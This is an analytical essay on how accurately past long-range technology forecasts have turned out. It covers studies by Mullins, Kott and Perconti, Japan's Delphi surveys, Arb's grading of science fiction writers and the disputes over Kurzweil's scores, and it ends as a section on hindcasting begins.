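Most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few famous examples. Muehlhauser noticed that writers who think it works list forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list embarrassing failures. Either list is easy to compile. George Cayley's forecast of flight, for example, is famous partly because people did fly. If a technology arrives within the next fifty years, and a thousand people each pick a year at random from that period, about twenty will pick the right one, and people will quote those twenty.

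A systematic study can have a milder form of this problem. Mullins collected 769 forecasts, of which 761 were specific enough to grade, but the team could determine the outcomes of only 435. The rest may have been more or less accurate on average. If half of the 435 had been right, the success rate for all 761 could have been anything from 29% to 71%. Mullins also left 12 forecasts with very large errors out of the statistical tests, which made the forecasters look slightly better because all 12 were failures.

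Forecasts that share an assumption don't provide separate tests. A forecaster in 1960 might have expected electricity to become almost free, and so predicted electric heating in every home, cheap fresh water from the sea and eight other results, each with a 70% chance. All ten would come true if electricity became almost free and fail if it didn't, so the forecaster would look either too timid or far too confident because of a single assumption.

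Mullins's 435 graded forecasts came from only 16 documents, an average of 27 each. Forecasts in one document often share authors, methods and a general view of the future. Statisticians have a standard approximation for how many independent forecasts such a collection is worth:

independent forecasts ≈ n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of forecasts, m is the average number per document, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two forecasts from the same document. Nobody has measured ρ for this collection. If it were 0.2, the 435 forecasts would provide about as much information as 70 independent ones.

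Forecasts of AGI are an extreme case. Thousands of people have given a date, but AGI will arrive at most once, and if it does, that single event will make some of them look right and the others wrong.

### Designing a better test

A forecaster who starts now can avoid most of these problems by settling the details in advance. A prediction of "capable household robots", for instance, could be replaced with the question of whether any company will, before 1 January 2040, sell a robot that can cook a simple meal in a kitchen it has never seen. The forecaster would name three judges and their successors, and the robot would pass if it succeeded in eight of ten kitchens that the judges chose. This sets the grade of arrival as a working example on sale, regardless of how many people buy one.

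Each forecaster would then record a probability for 2030, 2035 and 2040, along with the chance that no such robot will ever exist. Before anyone knew the result, the organisers would choose a proper scoring rule and a baseline, such as a constant yearly chance based on how long similar machines took to develop. They would also choose questions that don't all depend on one assumption, and publish the full list at the start so that nobody could later quote only the successes. Prizes for good scores would give people a reason to try, though a prize payable in 2040 is a weak incentive today.

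In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked specialists to rate possible research questions about AI forecasting. How best to validate forecasts scored highest for importance, at 4.62 out of 5, though only eight people rated it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want forecasters to predict events that judges can assess objectively and without ambiguity, but say these are very hard to define in practice. For difficult cases, they point to proposals for "resolution councils", panels that would decide whether an event had happened.

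A precise question may still miss what people care about. For example, a company could build a robot that passes the kitchen test and can do nothing else. Muehlhauser admits that most of Open Philanthropy's forecasts are imprecise, because the factors that matter most to a grant are often almost impossible to state exactly. Forecasters can reduce the risk of missing what matters by asking several precise questions about the same development, or by letting judges decide whether a broader description fits. But judges can disagree, and even a panel that has served for years may be unsure what the original forecasters meant.

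However it was designed, a study of 30-year forecasts that began today could not be completed until 2056. Anyone who wants an answer sooner has to grade old forecasts, despite their faults, or ask shorter-term questions and hope that skill at those carries over to long-term ones.

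## How old technology forecasts scored

Researchers have graded several thousand old forecasts about technology, and the share they judged successful ranges from 14% to 81%. Both the forecasts and the grading rules differed. If a forecaster in 1996 expected a technology by 2020 and it appeared in 2001, some graders would count the forecast as a success and others as a miss by 19 years.

### American predictions from 1890 to 1967

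*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in that period with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and even that count is generous because it includes things that had not fully arrived. The newest predictions were already 36 years old by 1976, so most of the failures were probably more than a few years late. Predictions that things would stay the same were no more or less accurate than predictions of change.

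The best-known list of technology forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener. They named 100 innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002) had a panel grade the list for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* and found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time.

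According to Muehlhauser (2017), eight judges scored each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant the judge wondered what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the 100 met that standard. This rule mixes whether a forecast came true with how impressive it was. If half the judges gave a forecast a 1 and the other half thought it had not happened yet, it would average 2 and count as accurate.

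The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and multiple uses for lasers. Among the lowest-rated were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Some of the successful forecasts were not difficult to make, since many large companies already used computers in 1967 and lasers had existed for seven years. There is also no baseline, such as a poll of other experts at the time, with which to compare Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

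They were clearly overconfident, however. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 arrived, their average Brier score was

0.45 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45

Giving every innovation a 50% chance would have scored better, at 0.25. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which they meant chances of perhaps 65% to 90%, but even at 65% the score would be 0.29. He favours the harsher reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations and gives odds of up to about 83% for them, so the innovations on the main list must have seemed more likely than that.

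### The effect of horizon

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested whether forecasts with longer horizons were less accurate, which neither of the studies above did, in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They used about 300 technology forecasts. Under the 30% rule, which allows an error of up to 30% of the horizon, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did. Of the nine attributes the researchers examined, only the horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

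Mullins, who had worked on that study, later applied the same rule to forecasts with horizons of ten years or more. Of the 435 forecasts her team could grade, 152 succeeded, or 35%. Unlike in the earlier study, the success rate was almost the same at every horizon.

Differences in subject explain little of the gap between the two success rates. Mullins included forecasts about population, the economy, energy and the environment, but the technology forecasts in her sample alone had a success rate of 37%. Her sample also had longer horizons, and so wider windows. About 60% of its forecasts were for more than 20 years ahead, a range that Fye and colleagues excluded. The wider windows help to explain why her longest-range forecasts did well, but those for 11 to 20 years ahead also succeeded 33% of the time.

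Mullins's team left 325 forecasts unverified because they ran out of time or could not find enough information. The overall success rate would have been 20% if all of these had failed and 63% if all had succeeded. Failures may be harder to verify than successes, because people write less about things that never happened. Mullins's client had chosen the source documents partly for their analytical rigour, so the documents may have been better than average.

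### Comparison with a random guess

The table compares Mullins's results with her own estimates of how often a random guess would succeed at each horizon.

| Horizon | Forecasts graded | Succeeded | A random guess would succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% | 12% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% | 13% to 22% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% | 23% to 38% |

The ten-year forecasts succeeded nearly three times as often as random guesses would have. The longest-range forecasts did little better than guesses, and those with horizons above 30 years perhaps did no better. Of the 32 forecasts her team graded from *The Year 2000*, 12 (38%) succeeded, while random guesses at a 33-year horizon would succeed 35% of the time. If the baseline for guesses is roughly right, Mullins's data support the conclusion of Fye and colleagues that skill declines at longer horizons.

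There is good reason to share Muehlhauser's doubts about this baseline. It spreads the possible dates evenly over 59 years, which Mullins got by adding the longest horizon in the sample (36 years) to the largest error left after she removed the outliers (23 years). A 100-year period would have been no less reasonable, but it would have cut the average success rate of a guess from 21% to 12%. The baseline also makes little sense for forecasts of a quantity, such as a city's population, where the obvious comparison is with a simple extension of the trend.

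The 21% is also too low for this sample, because it averages over horizons from one to 36 years, while every forecast in the study had a horizon of at least ten years. Giving the guesses the same horizons as the forecasts raises the figure to roughly 25%.

Mullins's statistical test does not support her conclusion that every forecasting method did better than guessing. A test of skill would normally assume that forecasters are no better than chance, and reject that assumption only if their results were too good to be plausible under it. Her test instead assumed that each method was at least as good as guessing, and rejected that only if the results were bad enough. A method could therefore pass with a poor score, as expert judgement did when only 10 of its 58 forecasts succeeded, or 17%, against 21% for a guess. An appendix, with a slightly different count of nine successes in 61, gives fairly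 strong evidence that the experts did worse than guessing.

Among the large groups of forecasts, those that extended numerical trends succeeded most often (49%), followed by those based on less formal analysis of trends (42%). Nearly all the expert forecasts came from the RAND report, so the gap between them and the trend forecasts may only reflect the questions in that report.

### Early and late errors

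Fye and colleagues concluded that forecasters expect events too late about as often as too early, as did Mullins. This finding would be surprising if enthusiasts usually underestimate how long technology takes.

Mullins could calculate the size of an error only if the event had happened. That was true of 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical tests, so the other 187 had no effect on the conclusion. Some of these were about quantities or conditions that were supposed to continue, for which "late" has no clear meaning. But if a new technology predicted for 1990 still does not exist, the forecast was decades too early, and the calculation excludes it.

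Only 19 of the 58 events the experts predicted had happened. Many of those 19 came sooner than expected, and the average across them was about six years early. That average is misleading on its own, because it leaves out the 39 events that had not happened and so makes the experts look too cautious.

### Military technology in 2020

The most favourable results come from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*. Kott was chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory and Perconti was its director. They took 81 forecasts for about 2020 from five sources from the 1990s, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with four to ten grades per forecast.

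The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts, or 81%, were at least half true. These figures are far higher than the 14% reported by Fye and colleagues, but the rules were very different. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a complete prototype, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, so a first working example was enough. They would also have accepted any date up to 2020, whereas under the 30% rule a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would succeed only if the event came between about 2013 and 2027.

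They also removed the forecasters' qualifications. When a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they graded the claim that it would be. One author, whose book contributed to 33 of the forecasts, had discussed the uncertainties at length. The score of 0.76 therefore measures how often the technologies arrived, not whether the forecasters expressed the right degree of confidence.

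Some of the forecasts contradicted each other, so the list reflects a debate more than any one forecaster's judgement. One source predicted an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft, and another predicted that no such gun would be available on aircraft or on the ground. Two other sources disagreed about airborne lasers.

When the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the graders they considered most knowledgeable, instead of averaging the scores. The graders finished by 2018, two years before the deadline. If this affected the score, it probably lowered it slightly, because some technologies could still have arrived in time.

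By a third measure, 89% of the forecasts pointed to areas where research was advancing and still attracting money. This is weak evidence of foresight, because an area may still be receiving money as a result of the forecasters' recommendation. One of the five sources was an Army planning project, and military forecasts exist partly to guide research spending.

Kott and Perconti think a more serious limitation is that they did not count important technologies the forecasters failed to predict. An army that prepares for every technology in a forecast could still face a weapon the forecasters missed.

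They mention a smaller study with a similar success rate. In 1981 a group predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. The group expected nine to happen and nine not to, and was right about 13, or 72%. Someone tossing a coin for each would do at least as well about one time in twenty.

### Japan's national surveys

Japan has the longest series of graded technology forecasts. Its government has surveyed experts about every five years since 1971, asking when each of several hundred developments will happen over roughly the next 30 years. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions at least twice. Before the second round they see a summary of everyone's answers, and many move towards the majority view.

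In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that expert panels later judged about 70% of the developments in the first five surveys to have happened at least in part. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) counts full and partial successes separately, as of about 20 years after each survey.

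| Survey | Developments forecast | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the 70% are partial successes. The panels could call a development partly realised if only some of what the topic described had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not others. Only one in ten developments from the 1992 survey was fully realised, but the survey looked ahead to 2020, so some of the others were not yet due. The later surveys also asked more about basic science.

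The figure for 1971 may be too high. According to NISTEP, the government institute that now runs the surveys, the first check covered only 530 of the 644 developments. These were the ones the experts had expected before 1991 and some they had expected later but that had apparently already happened. Counting later forecasts only if they have already come true raises the success rate.

The grading also ignored dates. The surveys recorded when the experts expected each development, but the panels did not compare these dates with the actual ones, because it was often hard to say exactly when something had happened. A development expected in 1980 that arrived in 2005 therefore counted as a success. The results are evidence about whether the experts could predict which developments would happen, but not when.

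The Institute for Future Engineering's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023) later checked 1,596 developments from the fifth, sixth and seventh surveys. Researchers looked for evidence such as press releases, asked a network of experts about unclear cases, and had specialists confirm the results. As in the previous check, about 70% had been realised at least in part. From the fifth survey, the sample included only forecasts previously counted as unrealised, which should have lowered the rate a little.

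Yokoo reports that technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, especially in medicine. In 1992, for example, the experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003. Drugs that stop cancer from spreading appeared in successive surveys, each time with a later expected date. For around 30% of the unrealised developments in the 1987 and 1992 surveys, the panels mentioned that another technology had taken over. The experts had expected a worldwide network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. They were much better at predicting what people would use a network for. The 1971 survey included a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels, and later ones included searching electronic libraries.

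The surveys could also miss an imminent breakthrough. In the sixth survey, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the experts had answered, so she was probably already alive when they did. Yokoo blames the Delphi method, which reports the middle of the range of opinion and can hide the views of a well-informed minority.

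### Specialists and generalists

The studies so far provide little evidence on whether knowing a subject helps. Wise found that accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) compared specialists with non-specialists more directly in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they had asked a total of 47 forecasters how likely various states were to test a nuclear weapon and declare that they had one within 5, 10 and 25 years. Fifteen of the forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons, and the rest were professionals from other fields.

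One of their measures, the area under the curve, shows how well a group can tell the states that will acquire weapons from those that won't. It is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about a state that did acquire them gave a higher probability than a randomly chosen forecast about a state that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Tetlock and colleagues' *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports that at 25 years the specialists scored 0.97 and the generalists 0.89. At five years the scores had been 0.98 and 0.93, so the specialists' score barely fell over the longer period.

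The table gives the average 25-year forecasts for some of the states.

| State | Tested a weapon within 25 years? | Specialists' average | Generalists' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | 75% | 54% |
| North Korea | Yes | 72% | 52% |
| Pakistan | Yes | 71% | 51% |
| Iran | No | 52% | 46% |
| Iraq | No | 37% | 49% |
| Saudi Arabia | No | 6% | 14% |
| Japan | No | 5% | 10% |
| Taiwan | No | 1% | 7% |

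The generalists' average forecasts also ranked the three new nuclear powers above the other states in the table, though only narrowly above Iraq. The generalists scored lower because their averages differed less between states and because individuals disagreed with each other. Averaging many forecasts removes some of this noise, and Tetlock and colleagues found that combining forecasts helped most for 25-year forecasts.

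The area under the curve ignores the size of the probabilities. A forecaster who gave every future nuclear power 3% and every other state 2% would get a perfect score. The specialists also did better on the Brier score, which does take size into account, averaging 0.034 over all three horizons against 0.057 for the generalists. Someone who had known in advance how often states would acquire weapons, but not which states would do so, would have scored about 0.08.

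But this evidence rests on very few events. Only five of the 42 outcomes at 25 years were positive, and they involved three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each appeared in both years' questions. The forecasters classified themselves as specialists or non-specialists, and they spent about a minute on each state. Tetlock and colleagues had also deliberately chosen slow-moving subjects in which prediction stood a chance. To test how much depended on luck, they recalculated the results as if Iran had acquired a weapon, which slightly increased the specialists' advantage. Adding Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya shrank the advantage but did not eliminate it.

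In the same study, however, specialists did no better than generalists at forecasting changes to national borders, and the scores of both groups fell from 0.86 at five years to 0.75 at 25 years. Poast suggests in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that outsiders underestimate the technical obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, whereas a well-informed reader of the news can understand a border dispute. When generalists gave a state more than a 50% chance of acquiring a nuclear weapon, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for specialists.

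Tetlock and colleagues discuss an explanation by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who thinks that expertise helps most when events follow a pattern that can be learned but is not obvious to everyone. This could reconcile the result with Wise's. Few countries can build a nuclear weapon without years of visible preparation, so a specialist knows what to look for. An inventor may give no such signs, and a specialist who knows today's methods well may not foresee a different one.

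The nuclear forecasts were also about which states would acquire a technology that had existed since 1945. They show that specialists can sometimes predict the spread of that technology decades ahead, but they don't show that specialists can predict an invention.

Poast also objects to grading such forecasts as simply right or wrong, because good ones are often conditional. The political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted in 1990 that Europe would return to violent instability, and many people count this as a failure. But he had assumed that NATO would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Kott and Perconti removed such conditions from their military forecasts.

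### Information technology and social effects

Forecasts about information technology did better than others in every study that made the comparison. Albright found that about 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Fye and colleagues also found higher accuracy for computers and robots but could not explain it from their data. In the Japanese surveys, a high share of the developments forecast in information and communication technology were fully realised, while forecasts about transport and energy did poorly.

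Kott and Perconti found the same pattern in weapons. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about vehicles, armour and munitions averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computing and communication already had long records of rising performance and falling cost, so forecasters could extend those trends. Mullins's finding that trend methods did best fits this explanation. But all these forecasts came from a period when Moore's law held, and extending a trend works well as long as the trend lasts. The studies can't show whether forecasters would have known in advance which trends would continue.

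Some information technologies may also have been easier to foresee because the forecasts about them were broad. A forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere, for example, would have come true in most futures where computers kept improving. Without a baseline for each field, nobody can tell how far the forecasters were skilled and how far the questions were easy.

There is less evidence that social effects are harder to predict than technologies. Wise found a statistically significant difference, but none of the later studies repeated the comparison. The closest is Mullins, who found that 19% of forecasts about the economy succeeded, against 37% of those about technology. This is only indirect support, because most of the economic forecasts were about growth and output, not the effects of any invention. Kott and Perconti avoided the question. They graded whether a technology worked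 but not how widely armies had adopted it, because adoption also depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out.

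## Why graders disagree about the same futurists

The research teams got different results because they graded different collections of forecasts, but graders also disagree about a single person. Ray Kurzweil considers 86% of his predictions for 2009 correct or nearly correct. Two groups of volunteers graded predictions for the same year from the same book and found 42% and 30% at least weakly true. A critic who graded another list of his predictions gave him 7%. The graders disagreed mainly about what should count as a correct prediction, and less about what had happened.

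### Arb's study of three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, asked how well thoughtful people predict technology decades ahead. To avoid choosing forecasters who were famous for being right, he chose the "Big Three" of science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their stories. The choice may still favour good forecasters, because a writer whose imagined future soon looked absurd was less likely to become a classic.

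Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the firm Arb Research to do the grading. Its researchers collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction, and searched them by hand and with software for predictions. They marked each prediction as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. It offered readers $5 for each correction it accepted.

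The table covers predictions with horizons of 30 years or more. The last three columns show how each writer's score depends on how the grader treats ambiguous cases.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Score if ambiguous cases are left out | If they count as wrong | If they count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
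| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Karnofsky left them out. He found Asimov's record impressive because many of the correct predictions were not obvious. In 1964, for example, Asimov expected that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their telephones. Karnofsky thought Clarke's successes less striking and Heinlein's record bad, but he called the overall record "fine". Arb's report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022), reached much the same verdict, that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

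Karnofsky admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine". Arb's graders tried to allow for difficulty by rating each prediction from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for "prescient, no trend to go off". Heinlein was right once in 17 attempts on predictions rated 4 or 5. Asimov was right 48% of the time on those predictions and Clarke 58%, compared with 42% and 45% on their easier ones. The samples are small enough for this difference to be chance, but the graders also knew the outcomes, so they may have rated some predictions as more prescient because they came true.

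### Luu's review of Wikipedia's futurists

Later in 2022 the programmer Dan Luu reviewed futurists from a list on Wikipedia and found that every one had a poor record. Only three had made enough precise predictions for him to give an accuracy rate. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%.

For contrast, Luu looked at people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% on nine predictions from 2004, and the economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets. Luu concluded that good forecasters know their subjects deeply, while futurists apply one or two big ideas to everything. The comparison is weak evidence for this conclusion, though it may be true. Luu chose the forecasters for their accuracy, as he acknowledges. Also, Yegge was mostly looking five to ten years ahead, and Caplan usually bet against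 other people's extreme claims.

Luu also thought that Karnofsky and Arb had been too generous. He counts near misses as misses, so he thinks leaving them out inflates the score. He would not have graded some of the predictions that Arb marked right. One was a series of questions about whether computers might spoil professional sport, and another was only that something "may well" happen. A third was that the effects of pollution would become more apparent, which merely continued a trend.

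Karnofsky's defenders reasonably reply that if someone in 1960 predicted an unlikely event for 2010 and it happened in 2011, the prediction was false as written but still showed foresight. They also object that Luu criticises futurists for being too certain but excludes statements in which they expressed doubt. Luu accepts that vague predictions and near misses are worth studying, but says that scores which include them aren't comparable with his.

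### Five scores for Kurzweil

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in his 1990s book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if the event was only a few years away, which he thought close enough because the book made predictions for decades, not single years.

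Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade 172 statements about 2009 from the same book. *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports their grades on a scale of true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false and false. He later repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers returned grades, according to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*.

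| Graders | Predictions | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct or a few years late | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | About a quarter |
| Luu | 59 for various dates up to 2019 | True as written | 7% |

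The highest and lowest scores are for different lists of predictions. Luu used a list from Wikipedia that draws on several of Kurzweil's books, because Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis had cited it in support of the 86% score. The three scores for the 2009 predictions are a better comparison, since those predictions all come from the same book. Lateness explains little of the difference between these three scores, because Kurzweil would still score 78% if the 12 late predictions were not counted as correct. The two groups of volunteers used the same scale, but their scores still differed by 12 percentage points.

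The score also depends on how one combines the grades. For 2019, about 12% of grades were "true". Luu objected that this is not the share of predictions that were true, since volunteers could skip any they liked. He averaged the grades for each prediction instead, and only 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true". Another reader removed the volunteers who had skipped many predictions and found that "true" was the most common grade for 14 predictions. The same grades can therefore give a score of 3%, 13% or, if "weakly true" also counts, about 25%.

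### Three predictions under four rules

In 1949 Heinlein wrote, "Space travel we will have, not fifty years from now, but much sooner." Arb marked this wrong. Readers objected that the first satellite launched eight years later and people walked on the Moon within 20 years. An Arb researcher replied that Heinlein meant mass travel, because the passage is about a frail aunt who has retired to the Moon. Both sides agree on what happened in space, but their grades differ because Heinlein was right if arrival means a first working example and wrong if it means wide use.

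Kurzweil predicted telephones that translate between languages as people speak. He acknowledged that none were on sale in June 2009, but said translation apps were among the most popular on smartphones by December. Luu judged a similar prediction from an earlier book to be wrong, because the technology was still basically hopeless in 2010. By 2025, Apple, Google and Samsung all sold phones that could translate a call as people spoke.

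The last example is a prediction that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked it wrong because the prediction covered all four sizes and only book-sized computers existed. Kurzweil has not published a grade for this exact wording, but he marked as correct a similar prediction that computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". His evidence included phones carried in pockets and music players worn as pins.

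| Rule | Space travel well before 1999 | Translating telephones by 2009 | Four sizes of computer by 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working example is enough | Right | Right | Right, if a music player is a computer |
| It must work well and be in wide use by the date | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The same, but late arrival counts | Wrong so far | Right | Wrong so far |
| The same as the second rule, but each part counts separately | Wrong | Wrong | One right, three wrong |

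Splitting a prediction into parts can raise or lower a forecaster's score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long journeys, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got one out of two even though the only interesting part had failed. Another grader, who required every part to be right, graded some of the same predictions and put Kurzweil at 10–20%. Armstrong had found about half at least partly true.

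A grader who splits predictions inconsistently can distort the score much more. Suppose a book makes ten predictions with four parts each, and five come true in full. If the grader counts each success as four predictions and each failure as one, the score is 20 out of 25, or 80%, instead of 50%. Nobody has shown that Kurzweil did this, but he and Armstrong did divide the same book differently.

A lax reading can also make a prediction too easy. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear as separate objects by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* points out that if smartphones fulfil this prediction, it had already come true when he made it, since people in his audience probably had them in their pockets. Checking whether a prediction was already true when made is a useful test of any generous reading. Luu applied a similar test to displays built into eyeglasses,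 which Kurzweil counted as a success because a few companies and armies had them. Pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so predicting such limited use for 2009 was no achievement.

Even on Luu's strict reading, some of the predictions that came true were easy. Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that translation software would be much better by 2019 and that the world economy would not collapse. Counting such predictions raises his score, but they give no evidence for or against his theory of accelerating growth, which is the reason people pay attention to his bolder predictions.

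### What would settle these disputes

Graders could agree on the wording, the grade of arrival and the treatment of late events before looking at any outcomes. Several people could then grade the whole list without knowing who had made each prediction. This would reduce the influence of a futurist's reputation, though many graders would recognise Kurzweil's ideas. It would also prevent futurists from grading themselves, which often produces high scores. In *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines judged 66% of his own forecasts correct and another 22% essentially correct. But Yegge gave himself a lower score than Luu gave him.

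Publishing how much the graders disagreed would show which predictions are too vague to score. For the 2019 predictions, Armstrong's *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores* gives each prediction's average grade, the spread of its grades, and the share of volunteers who could not decide. The most common grade for a prediction about cochlear implants was "true", but many volunteers marked it false or weakly false, probably because they understood "widely used" differently.

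Some disagreements are about facts. Kurzweil says some critics don't know what technology already exists, while his critics think he exaggerates how advanced and common it is. A commenter on Armstrong's results suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again. If their grades rose sharply, ignorance of existing technology would explain part of the disagreement.

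The difficulty of a prediction is harder to judge fairly after the event. The best evidence would be what other people expected at the time. Another commenter had read *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in high school and marked in the margins which predictions seemed right. With a few hundred such copies, researchers could measure how much better Kurzweil did than his readers. For new predictions, they can ask other people for their own forecasts on the day of publication.

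Language models could make repeated grading much cheaper. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, on a newspaper article by Asimov. The models found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had found and gave 7 of those 10 the same score. They were generally harsher than Arb. But GPT-4o found anywhere from 6 to 17 predictions in the same article. Spicer also adjusted the instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is not an independent check. Current models are far more capable and could grade a whole list under several rules, but somebody would still have to decide which rule fits the question.

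### Comparisons that survive a change of grader

Heinlein scores lowest of the three writers however one treats the ambiguous cases, but the order of Asimov and Clarke depends on that choice. Other graders' results are consistent with Heinlein's low score. In *Robert Heinlein’s famous predictions* (2007), the novelist John C. Wright defended him against a critic and called his predictions bold and accurate on the whole. But Wright gave only 6 of the 20 (30%) an A or a B, almost the same as Arb's 32%. Open Culture's *Sci-Fi Writer Robert Heinlein Imagines the Year 2000 in 1949* (2013) says in its headline that he got it "mostly wrong". Wright and Open Culture disagree more about how much to expect of a forecaster than about how many predictions came true.

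Different graders also gave similar scores to Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 innovations. A panel had found about 45 accurate. Hines wondered why that figure was so low, graded the list himself by a deliberately tough standard, and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000. Many of the items briefly described a single innovation and shared a deadline, which left less room for interpretation than Kurzweil's predictions.

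Kurzweil's exact score depends on who grades him, but the outside graders who worked through his predictions all support the conclusion that he overrates himself. None of them put him much above 50%. Hines called Kurzweil's self-assessment "essentially sound" but did not publish grades of his own. The volunteers' results also suggest that Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 were less accurate than those for 2009, although different people graded the two sets, and the second group's score for 2009 was only slightly higher than the score for 2019.

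The claim that science fiction writers forecast better than professional futurists is much less secure. Luu notes that Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein score well above the futurists he graded, even if the writers' near misses count as wrong. But he would have excluded many of the predictions that Arb marked right, and nobody has graded both groups by the same rules.

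## Testing trend forecasts on past data

Graders disagree about Kurzweil's predictions largely because they have to decide what each one meant. A rule that calculates future prices from past ones avoids this problem, because anyone can compare its forecast with the actual price. Researchers can also test the rule without waiting, by applying it to past data, which they call hindcasting. For example, they can use the prices known in 1980 to forecast the price in 1990, compare the forecast with the actual price, then repeat the test from 1981 and for dozens of other technologies.

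A hindcast is fair only if the forecast uses no information from after its starting date. Researchers can easily leave later prices out of the calculation, but they have more trouble keeping hindsight out of their choice of technologies, because they already know which ones succeeded.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They had 10 to 39 years of data on each technology's production and inflation-adjusted unit cost.

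Two of the rules matter most here. Moore's law, in its general form, is that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is that cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles. If C is the cost, t the time in years and x cumulative production, then

Moore's law: C = A · e^(−gt)

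Wright's law: C = B · x^(−w)

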